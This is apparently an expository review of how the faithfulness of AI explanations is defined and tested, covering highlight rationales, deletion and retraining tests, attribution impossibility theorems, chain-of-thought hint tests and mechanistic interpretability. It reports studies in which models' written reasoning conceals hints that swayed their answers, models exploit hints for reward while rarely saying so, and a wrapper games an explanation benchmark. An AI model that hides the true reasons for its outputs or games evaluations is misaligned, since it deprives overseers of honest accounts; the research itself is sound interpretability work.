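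The other case is an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" is associated with negative reviews, and also that people don't give this as a reason. It chooses "negative" because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed", and the predictor then outputs "negative". The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received, but a reader will think that the reviewer's disappointment led to the prediction.

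Drawing on Miller's review, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people infer a chain of causes from an explanation and also attribute something like an intention to whatever produced it. They may read a highlight as a summary the model made before deciding, or as evidence it offers for a decision already made. An explanation has *aligned faithfulness* if it describes the causes correctly and the model also behaves as people will naturally suppose. The Iran case can be explained more simply. The selector is part of the model, so the highlight is faithful to one step but leaves out the step that mattered.

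Jacovi and Goldberg don't think the solution is to make explanations more plausible, because the person asking wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. They also regard designing a system to persuade as an ethical problem. They propose changing the order so that the predictor first decides from the full text, the selector then looks for words that support the decision, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same output from those words alone.

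This guarantees that the highlighted words are enough for the output, but not that they made the difference. If "disappointed" alone also leads to "negative", it could pass the check even though the predictor relied on "Iran" when it read the full review. Partly because many highlights can pass, Jacovi and Goldberg add a contrast. In one example, a model mislabelled an article about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology rather than business. It labelled the article correctly without the title, but adding back just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title brought back the error. A developer learns much more from this than from a highlight that merely supports the label.

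### The graded notion in recent work

One way to measure faithfulness is to split an explanation into single claims and check each one. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does this for explanations in which a language model puts feature attributions for a clinical prediction into words. The share of claims that are true indicates how faithful the explanation is, and a doctor can see which claims failed. But a simple count gives trivial and crucial claims equal weight, and leaving claims out can raise the score.

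A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, examine a method in which one copy of a language model describes an internal state in English and another copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description. The published systems recover about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the states. In one of their examples, the description is that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to identify the state. If someone replaced the second half with a false account of what the state does, the score would fall only to the extent that the new wording made the reconstruction worse. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score shows whether a description contains enough information to identify a state, not whether the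 description is true.

Shanklin and colleagues explain why different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Each measure depends on choices about what the explanation claims, which changes to the input will test that claim, and how to combine the results. On their view, the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, and the purpose of the explanation has to justify them. They examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing the reasons in a bank's refusal notice. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference between their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. The reason given to Ruth would be debt if Tom were the reference, but missed payments if Inga were. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's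 choices but doesn't settle all of them.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models because researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. This complicates Jacovi and Goldberg's hope of measuring faithfulness task by task. If a method scores well on film reviews and badly on question answering, it may be less faithful on the second task, or the measure's assumptions may hold for only one of the tasks.

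## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests show

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they can't compare an explanation with an opaque model's reasoning. They predict what should happen if the explanation is faithful, then change the input, the weights or the explanation itself to check the prediction. These predictions rest on assumptions like the three that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, so a test can fail a faithful explanation or pass an unfaithful one.

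### Deleting the important words

The usual test of a feature attribution deletes the parts of the input with the highest scores and runs the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave this test a standard form for language tasks, along with seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support the right answer. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its chosen label for the text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

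comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Take the review "The acting was dull and the plot was awful", and suppose the model labels it negative with a probability of 0.95. With some more invented probabilities, three possible highlights score as follows:

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability from them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
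|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| "dull", "awful" | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| "acting", "plot" | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score, and the second highlight does best on both. But highlighting the whole sentence would get a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so the scores are only comparable between highlights of similar length. For attributions that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results.

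On film reviews, deleting words in a random order gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.058. Attention weights scored 0.129, and LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, scored 0.187. Attention weights matched the words people had marked more closely than LIME did, so the more plausible attribution did worse on this test of faithfulness.

A high comprehensiveness score shows that the model becomes less confident without the highlighted words. A low score doesn't show that the model ignored them, as the review with both "awful" and "terrible" illustrated. A good sufficiency score shows that the highlighted words alone can produce the output, but the model may still not have relied on them, as with the review about Iran. A bad sufficiency score shows that the highlight left out something the model needs, provided that the model responds sensibly to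 a few isolated words.

### Inputs unlike the training data

That condition often isn't met. No one would write "The acting was and the plot was" in a review, and a model trained only on real reviews may respond to it unpredictably. If its confidence drops, we can't tell whether the cause was the loss of "dull" and "awful" or the broken sentence. Blacking out part of a scan causes the same problem.

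Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining as a remedy. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the training and test sets, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the gaps no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. Several popular attribution methods chose pixels no better than chance. ERASER's test is similar but uses the original model without retraining it.

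Retraining tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a hospital's network relies on a clinic's stamp, and an attribution highlights the stamp. If we remove the stamp from every scan and retrain, the new network may learn to use nodules and be just as accurate. The attribution would then fail the test, even though it was correct for the original network. A large loss of accuracy shows that the remaining pixels couldn't replace the information in the deleted ones, but a small loss is weak evidence about what the original network used.

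Developers can also exploit the fact that the altered inputs look different from ordinary text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether a text is intact, has lost its highlighted words or consists only of them, and adjusts the model's confidence to improve the test score. On articles about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's score on the task stayed at 58.2. So these scores aren't safe evidence when a developer has an incentive to raise them.

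### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and redrew the saliency maps for the same images. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but those from some other popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. They looked rather like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

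Failing this check is serious, because a map that looks the same after the network's learning has been erased can't explain what the network learned. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights somehow. A method that added up all the weights and used the total to seed a random choice of pixels would also pass.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some methods come with mathematical guarantees, which people often take as a reason to trust the methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine two such guarantees in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Both are defined relative to a baseline, which may be one reference example or a set of them. An attribution method is *complete* if the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model adds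 up separate effects of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, in thousands, and the baseline is a person with no income. An applicant earns 40. Completeness forces the score for income to be the model's output at 40 minus its output at 0. Now compare two models:

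- Model A starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 for each extra thousand, reaching 10 at an income of 40.
- Model B starts at 0, rises by 1 for each thousand up to an income of 20, and then falls by 0.5 for each thousand, so it is also at 10 when income is 40.

Income gets a score of +10 under both models. But a small rise in income would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, so she can't tell from the attribution which to expect.

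Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model in the class being considered has both. The first assumption is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple bends outside it, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

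It follows that no rule for reading the scores can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. Say a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with income. Call the chance that she correctly says "falls" the sensitivity, and the chance that she correctly says "rises" the specificity, taking the least favourable model in each case. The theorem is that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and she could get a total of 1 by tossing a coin.

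This is a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better. To check this, the researchers trained networks on eight standard datasets and used each explanation method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

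The +10 correctly states how the applicant's output differs from that of someone with no income, so the theorems don't show that the scores are false. The mistake is to read the +10 as a prediction of what would happen if she earned a little more. Most attribution methods still describe linear models correctly, and gradients still correctly detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Someone with a specific question can also test it by running the model repeatedly. For example, the bank can enter incomes of 39 and 41 to see how small changes affect the output, without using attribution.

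Related results rest on other assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features that nearly determine one another, such as monthly and yearly salary. Two training runs may produce equally good models, one using the monthly figure and the other the yearly one. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't also be stable unless it places neither figure above the other. This matters to a bank that retrains its model every night, but an applicant asking about the model that refused her needs only a ranking that is faithful to that model.

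### The hint test

Language models can write their own explanations, and the best-known test of these resembles slipping a student the answer and seeing whether she admits it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
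4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues used examples where the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for wrong answers.

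In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In another experiment, training could lead models to exploit hints for reward while their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

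In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. In one, a Stanford professor favours an answer; in another, the model gave that answer in an earlier conversation. Others put the answer in a metadata tag, reveal what an automatic grader expects, or present the answer as taken from the answer key without authorisation. The sixth reorders the options. The five hints that add text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

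DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that his criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader. The two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to assign DeepSeek-R1 a single level of faithfulness.

The result also depends on whether people read the reasoning or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes the gap to suggest that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, because the prompt required them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, a user who sees only the reply will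 usually not learn about the hint.

A text that fails the test left out something that changed the answer, as long as the hint really did change it. Each question ran only once with each hint, and adding any sentence might sometimes make a model switch answers. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with the hint about an earlier conversation, so chance switches could account for a noticeable share of those 650. Running the same questions with an irrelevant sentence, as Rastogi did in his study of rejected options, would show how large that share is.

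Passing shows that the text disclosed this one factor. The other steps in the text may have played no part in producing the answer, and the model may have relied on other factors that the text doesn't mention. A model that discloses one hint may also fail to disclose others. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

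### Deciding what counts as a mention

Someone also has to judge whether the text acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a rate of 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the texts without such phrases gave 82.6 per cent. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, gave 69.7 per cent. The last two methods disagreed most about the professor:

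| Hint | Phrases plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A metadata tag | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's hint, the two methods agreed on 56.5 per cent of cases. But two judges with these pass rates would agree on 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 53.7 per cent, by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

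κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The choice of method even reorders the models. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the twelve by one method and seventh by the other.

A model that would otherwise have answered B might write, "The professor says C. Working it out for myself, I also get C." This mentions the hint but denies that it mattered, which could mislead a reader more than not mentioning the hint at all. Counting mentions is enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present, but anyone who wants the text to give the real reason needs the stricter criterion.

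### Does silence mean the reasoning is unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete texts as unfaithful. A network computes along many paths at once, so any short text must leave some out. Using three small models, they first reproduced the usual result, with at least 80 per cent of the texts failing the hint test. They then tested whether the failed texts had any effect on the models' answers.

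One of these is the filler-token test, which replaces the whole chain of thought with dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the text. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed this one, and the figure reached 72 per cent for one larger model. Another test trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then has it answer without writing out any reasoning. With one of the small models, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way passed. Early answering, which *CASE* (2026) uses alongside the filler-token test, cuts the reasoning off after each sentence. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the remaining sentences probably didn't change it.

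Passing one of these tests shows that the text, or the knowledge in one of its steps, affected the answer, but not that the model used the text in the way a reader would suppose. If the test is failed, the model could reach the same answer without the text, though it may still have used it. Barez and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, in which a model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted. The model may have had several ways to work out the answer. Barez and colleagues also point out that edited reasoning can be unlike anything the model would write, so these tests have the same weakness as deleting words from a review.

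Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Suppose *n* sampled texts for a question lead to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* texts, drawn from those *n*, mentions it is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. If 2 texts out of 10 mention the hint, a single draw finds a mention with probability 0.2, and four draws find one with probability 1 − 70/210 ≈ 0.67. For one small model given the professor's hint, the measure came close to 0.9 with 16 draws. The other two stayed below 0.5, and with hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra draws hardly helped any of the three.

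They take the rise as evidence that the silent texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the measure has to rise with *k* whenever some texts mention the hint. If each text had an independent 20 per cent chance of mentioning it, 16 texts would include a mention about 97 per cent of the time, whether or not the silent ones were faithful. They reply that a random process wouldn't leave the other two hints flat, but it would if each text had almost no chance of mentioning those hints. Also, a doctor usually reads only one explanation, so a mention in one of the other 15 wouldn't help.

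Their causal mediation analysis is more persuasive. It splits the effect of a hint into a part that acts directly and a part that acts through the written reasoning. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, old reasoning) − *p*(plain question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(plain question, new reasoning) − *p*(plain question, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it. Suppose the plain question with the old reasoning gives 0.10. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If the plain question with the new reasoning gives 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.50. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects in all three small models, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor.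 This reasoning helped to produce the answer rather than only justifying one already settled.

This refutes the claim that a text that doesn't mention the hint must have no effect on the output, but it doesn't make the text a good explanation. A text can pass on a hint's influence by arguing badly for the hinted answer. Its reader would see an argument that affected the output but still not know why the model had argued for C rather than B.

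### Text that the model needs

Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as a faithful explanation only if it has four properties: changing a step can change the answer, the answer depends on the stated reasoning, the text discloses every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound, meaning that it follows proper standards such as logic. They concede that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then call the four properties jointly necessary. The concession is the better view, since a description of bad reasoning can still be accurate.

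There is also evidence from studies that don't use hints. Researchers who examined the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined something like a remembered table of rough sums with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Other researchers have found that models sometimes make a mistake in their written steps and then correct it without saying so. For example, a model might give the long side of a triangle as 16 and use the correct value of 13 a few lines later, so a reader who followed the written steps would not get the right answer.

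Of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, 21.7 per cent based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so. A language model did most of the classifying from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate.

The main reply is that a model sometimes needs the text. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before it writes something down. To multiply two long numbers, it may have to write out partial results and read them back in. The text is then part of the computation that produces the answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued along these lines, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises their finding: reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task. The paper also mentions evidence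 of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

The reply and the hint test are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any steps, so the hint's influence can stay out of the text, whereas a long plan or a hard calculation needs written steps. A chain of thought could therefore reveal a great deal about how a model solved a difficult problem and nothing about a professor's remark that swayed its answer. Barez and colleagues accept that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task, but they object to relying on the text without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava say that not all chains of thought are faithful.

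A model may also depend on its chain of thought without using the words in their ordinary sense. Some models solve more problems when they can write meaningless filler before answering, presumably because the extra tokens allow more computation. Models trained on corrupted reasoning can do about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. So if a model fails a hard task without its chain of thought, we know the tokens were part of the computation, but we still have to check whether the sentences describe it.

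### Do the measures agree with one another?

Tests of faithfulness do not work very well. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two measures of faithfulness to written explanations from four models. On a set of commonsense questions, the measures disagreed about 48 per cent of the explanations on average, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) introduces a measure of whether internal features shared by the reasoning and the answer drive the answer. In a small comparison with one model, it correlated at about 0.10 with measures that edit the text, 0.25 with the test that makes a model forget a step, and 0.30 with a measure based on the model's internal circuits. According to the paper, these weak correlations are expected because the measures examine different things. That is reasonable, since being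 told about a hint is different from depending on a written step. But a measure that tracked nothing of interest would also correlate weakly with the others, so these results aren't evidence for the new measure.

To show that a measure works, researchers need cases in which they already know how faithful the explanation is. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tries to provide such cases using two models, one of which mentions influences on its answers more often than the other. Most of the proposed measures ranked the two models as predicted, but one meant to detect whether the reasoning is necessary ranked them in the opposite order. The prediction was based on how often the models mention influences, however, and Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning every influence. If they are right, the prediction may be at fault rather than the measure.

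Looking inside the model doesn't by itself avoid the problem. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal states into words at each token it writes, then train a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from those words. This may show where the written reasoning differs from the computation. But such a classifier learns from examples already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so it will reproduce the errors of whatever test supplied the labels.

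## Mechanism: explanation by the parts inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts of neural networks and how those parts cause the networks' behaviour, because a network's outputs don't reveal the steps behind them. A sorted list, for example, doesn't reveal whether insertion sort or merge sort produced it. Practitioners claim that training creates definite mechanisms inside a network, and that an explanation can be wrong about these mechanisms even if it predicts every output correctly.

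In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels for understanding a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, such as putting a list in order. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and which steps it follows, which is where the two sorting programs differ. The implementation level covers the physical means of carrying out those steps, which for merge sort could be a phone or a pack of cards. For a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the weights and their multiplications at the implementation level, where researchers already know nearly everything. They want explanations at the two higher levels, detailed enough for a programmer to turn into working code.

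### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic if it has four properties:

- *Model-level*: it explains the network itself, not the larger system that chooses tokens from the network's output or calls other tools. Reading a chain of thought therefore doesn't count.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails if there is no aether.
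- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows the causes step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that an experiment could show to be wrong.

They don't claim that other kinds of explanation are worse. Most accounts of large networks would probably fail the ban on gaps, so it works better as an aim than as a requirement. They also acknowledge a drawback of the model-level requirement. People use whole systems, and an account of one network may not explain a system that runs it many times or combines several agents.

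### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi aim for *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the steps to match too. Let *x*ᵢ be the network's internal values, or activations, at layer *i*, and let *s*ᵢ be the values that the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that

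*s*ᵢ ≈ *x*ᵢ at every layer *i*

A description of merge sort would be behaviourally faithful to a network that had learned insertion sort, but not explanatorily faithful.

A perfect copy of the network is a problem for this definition because it matches every activation at every layer, which makes it perfectly faithful in both senses, but it explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a complete trace of the calculation is neither concise nor illuminating, and they want explanations to compress the calculation as well as match it.

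The opposite case is harder. Suppose a network with 12 layers adds three numbers, and someone explains that it adds the first two and then adds the third. This may be exactly right, but it has only two steps, so it gives no *s*ᵢ for most of the layers. Where it does give a value, it gives a single number such as 9, while the layer holds hundreds of numbers, and the definition gives no way to compare them. Read literally, the definition ranks a useless copy above a correct summary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a looser version of the requirement, that the explanation match the network's causal structure at each stage. This version is better, but it needs a rule for pairing the stages of an explanation with parts of a network.

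### Features and circuits

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so units may be poor parts to use in an explanation. A layer can also represent more concepts than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units gives three concepts the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The two values in an activation of (−1, 1.74) mean little separately, but together they are twice the second direction, so the second concept is present with a strength of 2. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at a time, because if all three are present equally strongly, they cancel out to (0, 0) and nobody can recover them.

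Sparse autoencoders search for such directions. A researcher trains a second, smaller network to turn each activation *h* into a list *f* of feature strengths, none of them negative, and then to rebuild *h* from that list using a table of directions *D*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *Df*‖² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + ...)

The first term penalises lost information, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers then look at which texts make a feature strong and name it accordingly, for example "French text".

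Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method relies on the human assumption that features are sparse and correspond to directions. If a network stores something in another way, a sparse autoencoder may miss it or break it into misleading pieces. The name given to a feature also needs checking. Following Jacqueline Harding, they say that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and putting the same pattern into the wrong place makes the network err in a predictable way. For example, inserting the "French text" pattern while the network reads English should make it more likely to treat the text as French. Carrying information isn't enough, because researchers can read information from activations that play no causal role in the network's behaviour, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues note in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*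 (2021).

Research on circuits looks for the components that carry out a given task. In an influential 2023 paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that use attention weights to move information between tokens. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

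To test the circuit, they knocked out heads by replacing their outputs with averages from other sentences. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name when only the heads in *C* are working normally, and let *M* be the whole network. A good circuit should meet three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- *Completeness*: for every set *K* of heads in *C*, |*F*(*M* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is small.
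- *Minimality*: for every head *v* in *C*, there is a set *K* of other heads in *C* such that |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)| is large.

A made-up network shows why all three are needed. Suppose *F* is 3 if head A or head B is working, and 0 if neither is. A circuit containing only A is faithful because it scores 3, like the whole network. But it is incomplete, because if we knock out A, the circuit scores 0 while the network still scores 3 using B. A circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal because removing A makes a difference once B is gone, even though removing A alone changes nothing.

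GPT-2 small has heads like B, which take over when the researchers knock out the main name-copying heads. The 26 heads scored 3.10 against 3.56 for the whole network, or 87 per cent, and when the researchers searched for the worst sets *K*, they found large gaps. The circuit is therefore fairly faithful but not complete. "Faithfulness" in this list is only behavioural faithfulness, whereas completeness goes further by comparing the circuit with the network after damage to both. (Other circuits might fit the same behaviour just as well.)

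### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction supplies the missing rule for pairing an explanation with a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to protect the field from "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The explanation takes the form of a simple causal model, and a mapping translates the network's states into states of that model. Two conditions must hold:

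1. Every state of the simple model is the translation of some state of the network.
2. An intervention on the simple model has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Here is a tiny version. The proposed explanation is that the network first calculates *S* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *S* + *z*. The network's middle layer has two units,

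*u*₁ = *x* + *y* + 3*z*

*u*₂ = *x* + *y* − *z*

and its output is (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2. Neither unit holds *S*, but a combination of them does, since *S* = (*u*₁ + 3*u*₂)/4 and *z* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/4. These two equations are the mapping. It meets the first condition, because any values of *S* and *z* correspond to some values of the units.

To test the second condition, we run the network on two inputs and move one value from one run to the other, which researchers call an interchange intervention. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units are 12 and 0 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 7), they are 30 and 2 and the output is 16. In the simple model, we take *S* = 9 from the second run, put it into the first, and get 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, setting *S* to 9 while keeping *z* at 3 means setting the units to 18 and 6, and the output is (18 + 6)/2 = 12. The outputs match, as they would for any other pair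 of inputs.

If the network instead added *y* and *z* first, as a rival explanation holds, the corresponding test would give 1 + 12 = 13. But *y* + *z* can't be recovered from this layer, because the layer gives the same output for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), and *y* + *z* is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

An earlier layer that only stored *x*, *y* and *z* would pass the test for both explanations, even though it hadn't added anything. We could set *x* + *y* to 9 there by changing *x* to 7, and the network would still output 12. To show that a layer has added *x* and *y*, researchers also need to show that they can no longer change the two separately. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison in a GPT-2 small trained on such sums, testing each layer against five hypotheses: that it has added nothing, one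 of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers.

In a large network nobody knows the right combination of units in advance, so a training procedure searches for one. Researchers measure its success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such tests in which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead describes how to train a network to match a chosen causal model. Such networks could help researchers check the search methods, because they would already know what the search should find.

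### When a successful intervention misleads

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that an intervention can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. A toy network of the kind they describe has three units and returns its input. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it. With an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3, and with an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

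Suppose someone claims that the average of units 1 and 2 represents the input. This average is 1.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second. To move the second value into the first run, they add 1 to both units, which makes the layer (4, 1, 3) and the output 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The claim passes the test perfectly, even though unit 3 alone determines the output in normal use. The intervention changed the output by activating unit 2, which is otherwise inactive.

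Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this standard, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.) The mistake is easy to expose in the toy network, because moving the value of unit 1 or unit 2 alone changes nothing, while moving unit 3's changes the output to 5. In a real network, a direction can be divided up in many more ways, so the mistake is harder to rule out. Researchers who report a successful intervention should also show that the network relies on the same route when nobody intervenes.

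Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general objection. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the mapping may be. They prove that, without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under some further assumptions. The most important is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the exact input. A mapping can then work out the input from the layer, calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires, and treat the result as something the network had stored. When someone changes that value, the mapping picks activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. So the mapping does the algorithm's work. (The two-unit layer above escapes the theorem because it has discarded *x* and *y* as separate numbers. Sutter and colleagues think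 language models come close to keeping everything.)

Their experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. They used the same naming task as Kevin Wang and colleagues, with language models that had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Using a flexible mapping, they matched a simple algorithm for the task perfectly to models of every size while their weights were still random. In the largest model, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, the match was nearly perfect throughout training. We therefore can't infer what a network has learned from a perfect score obtained this way.

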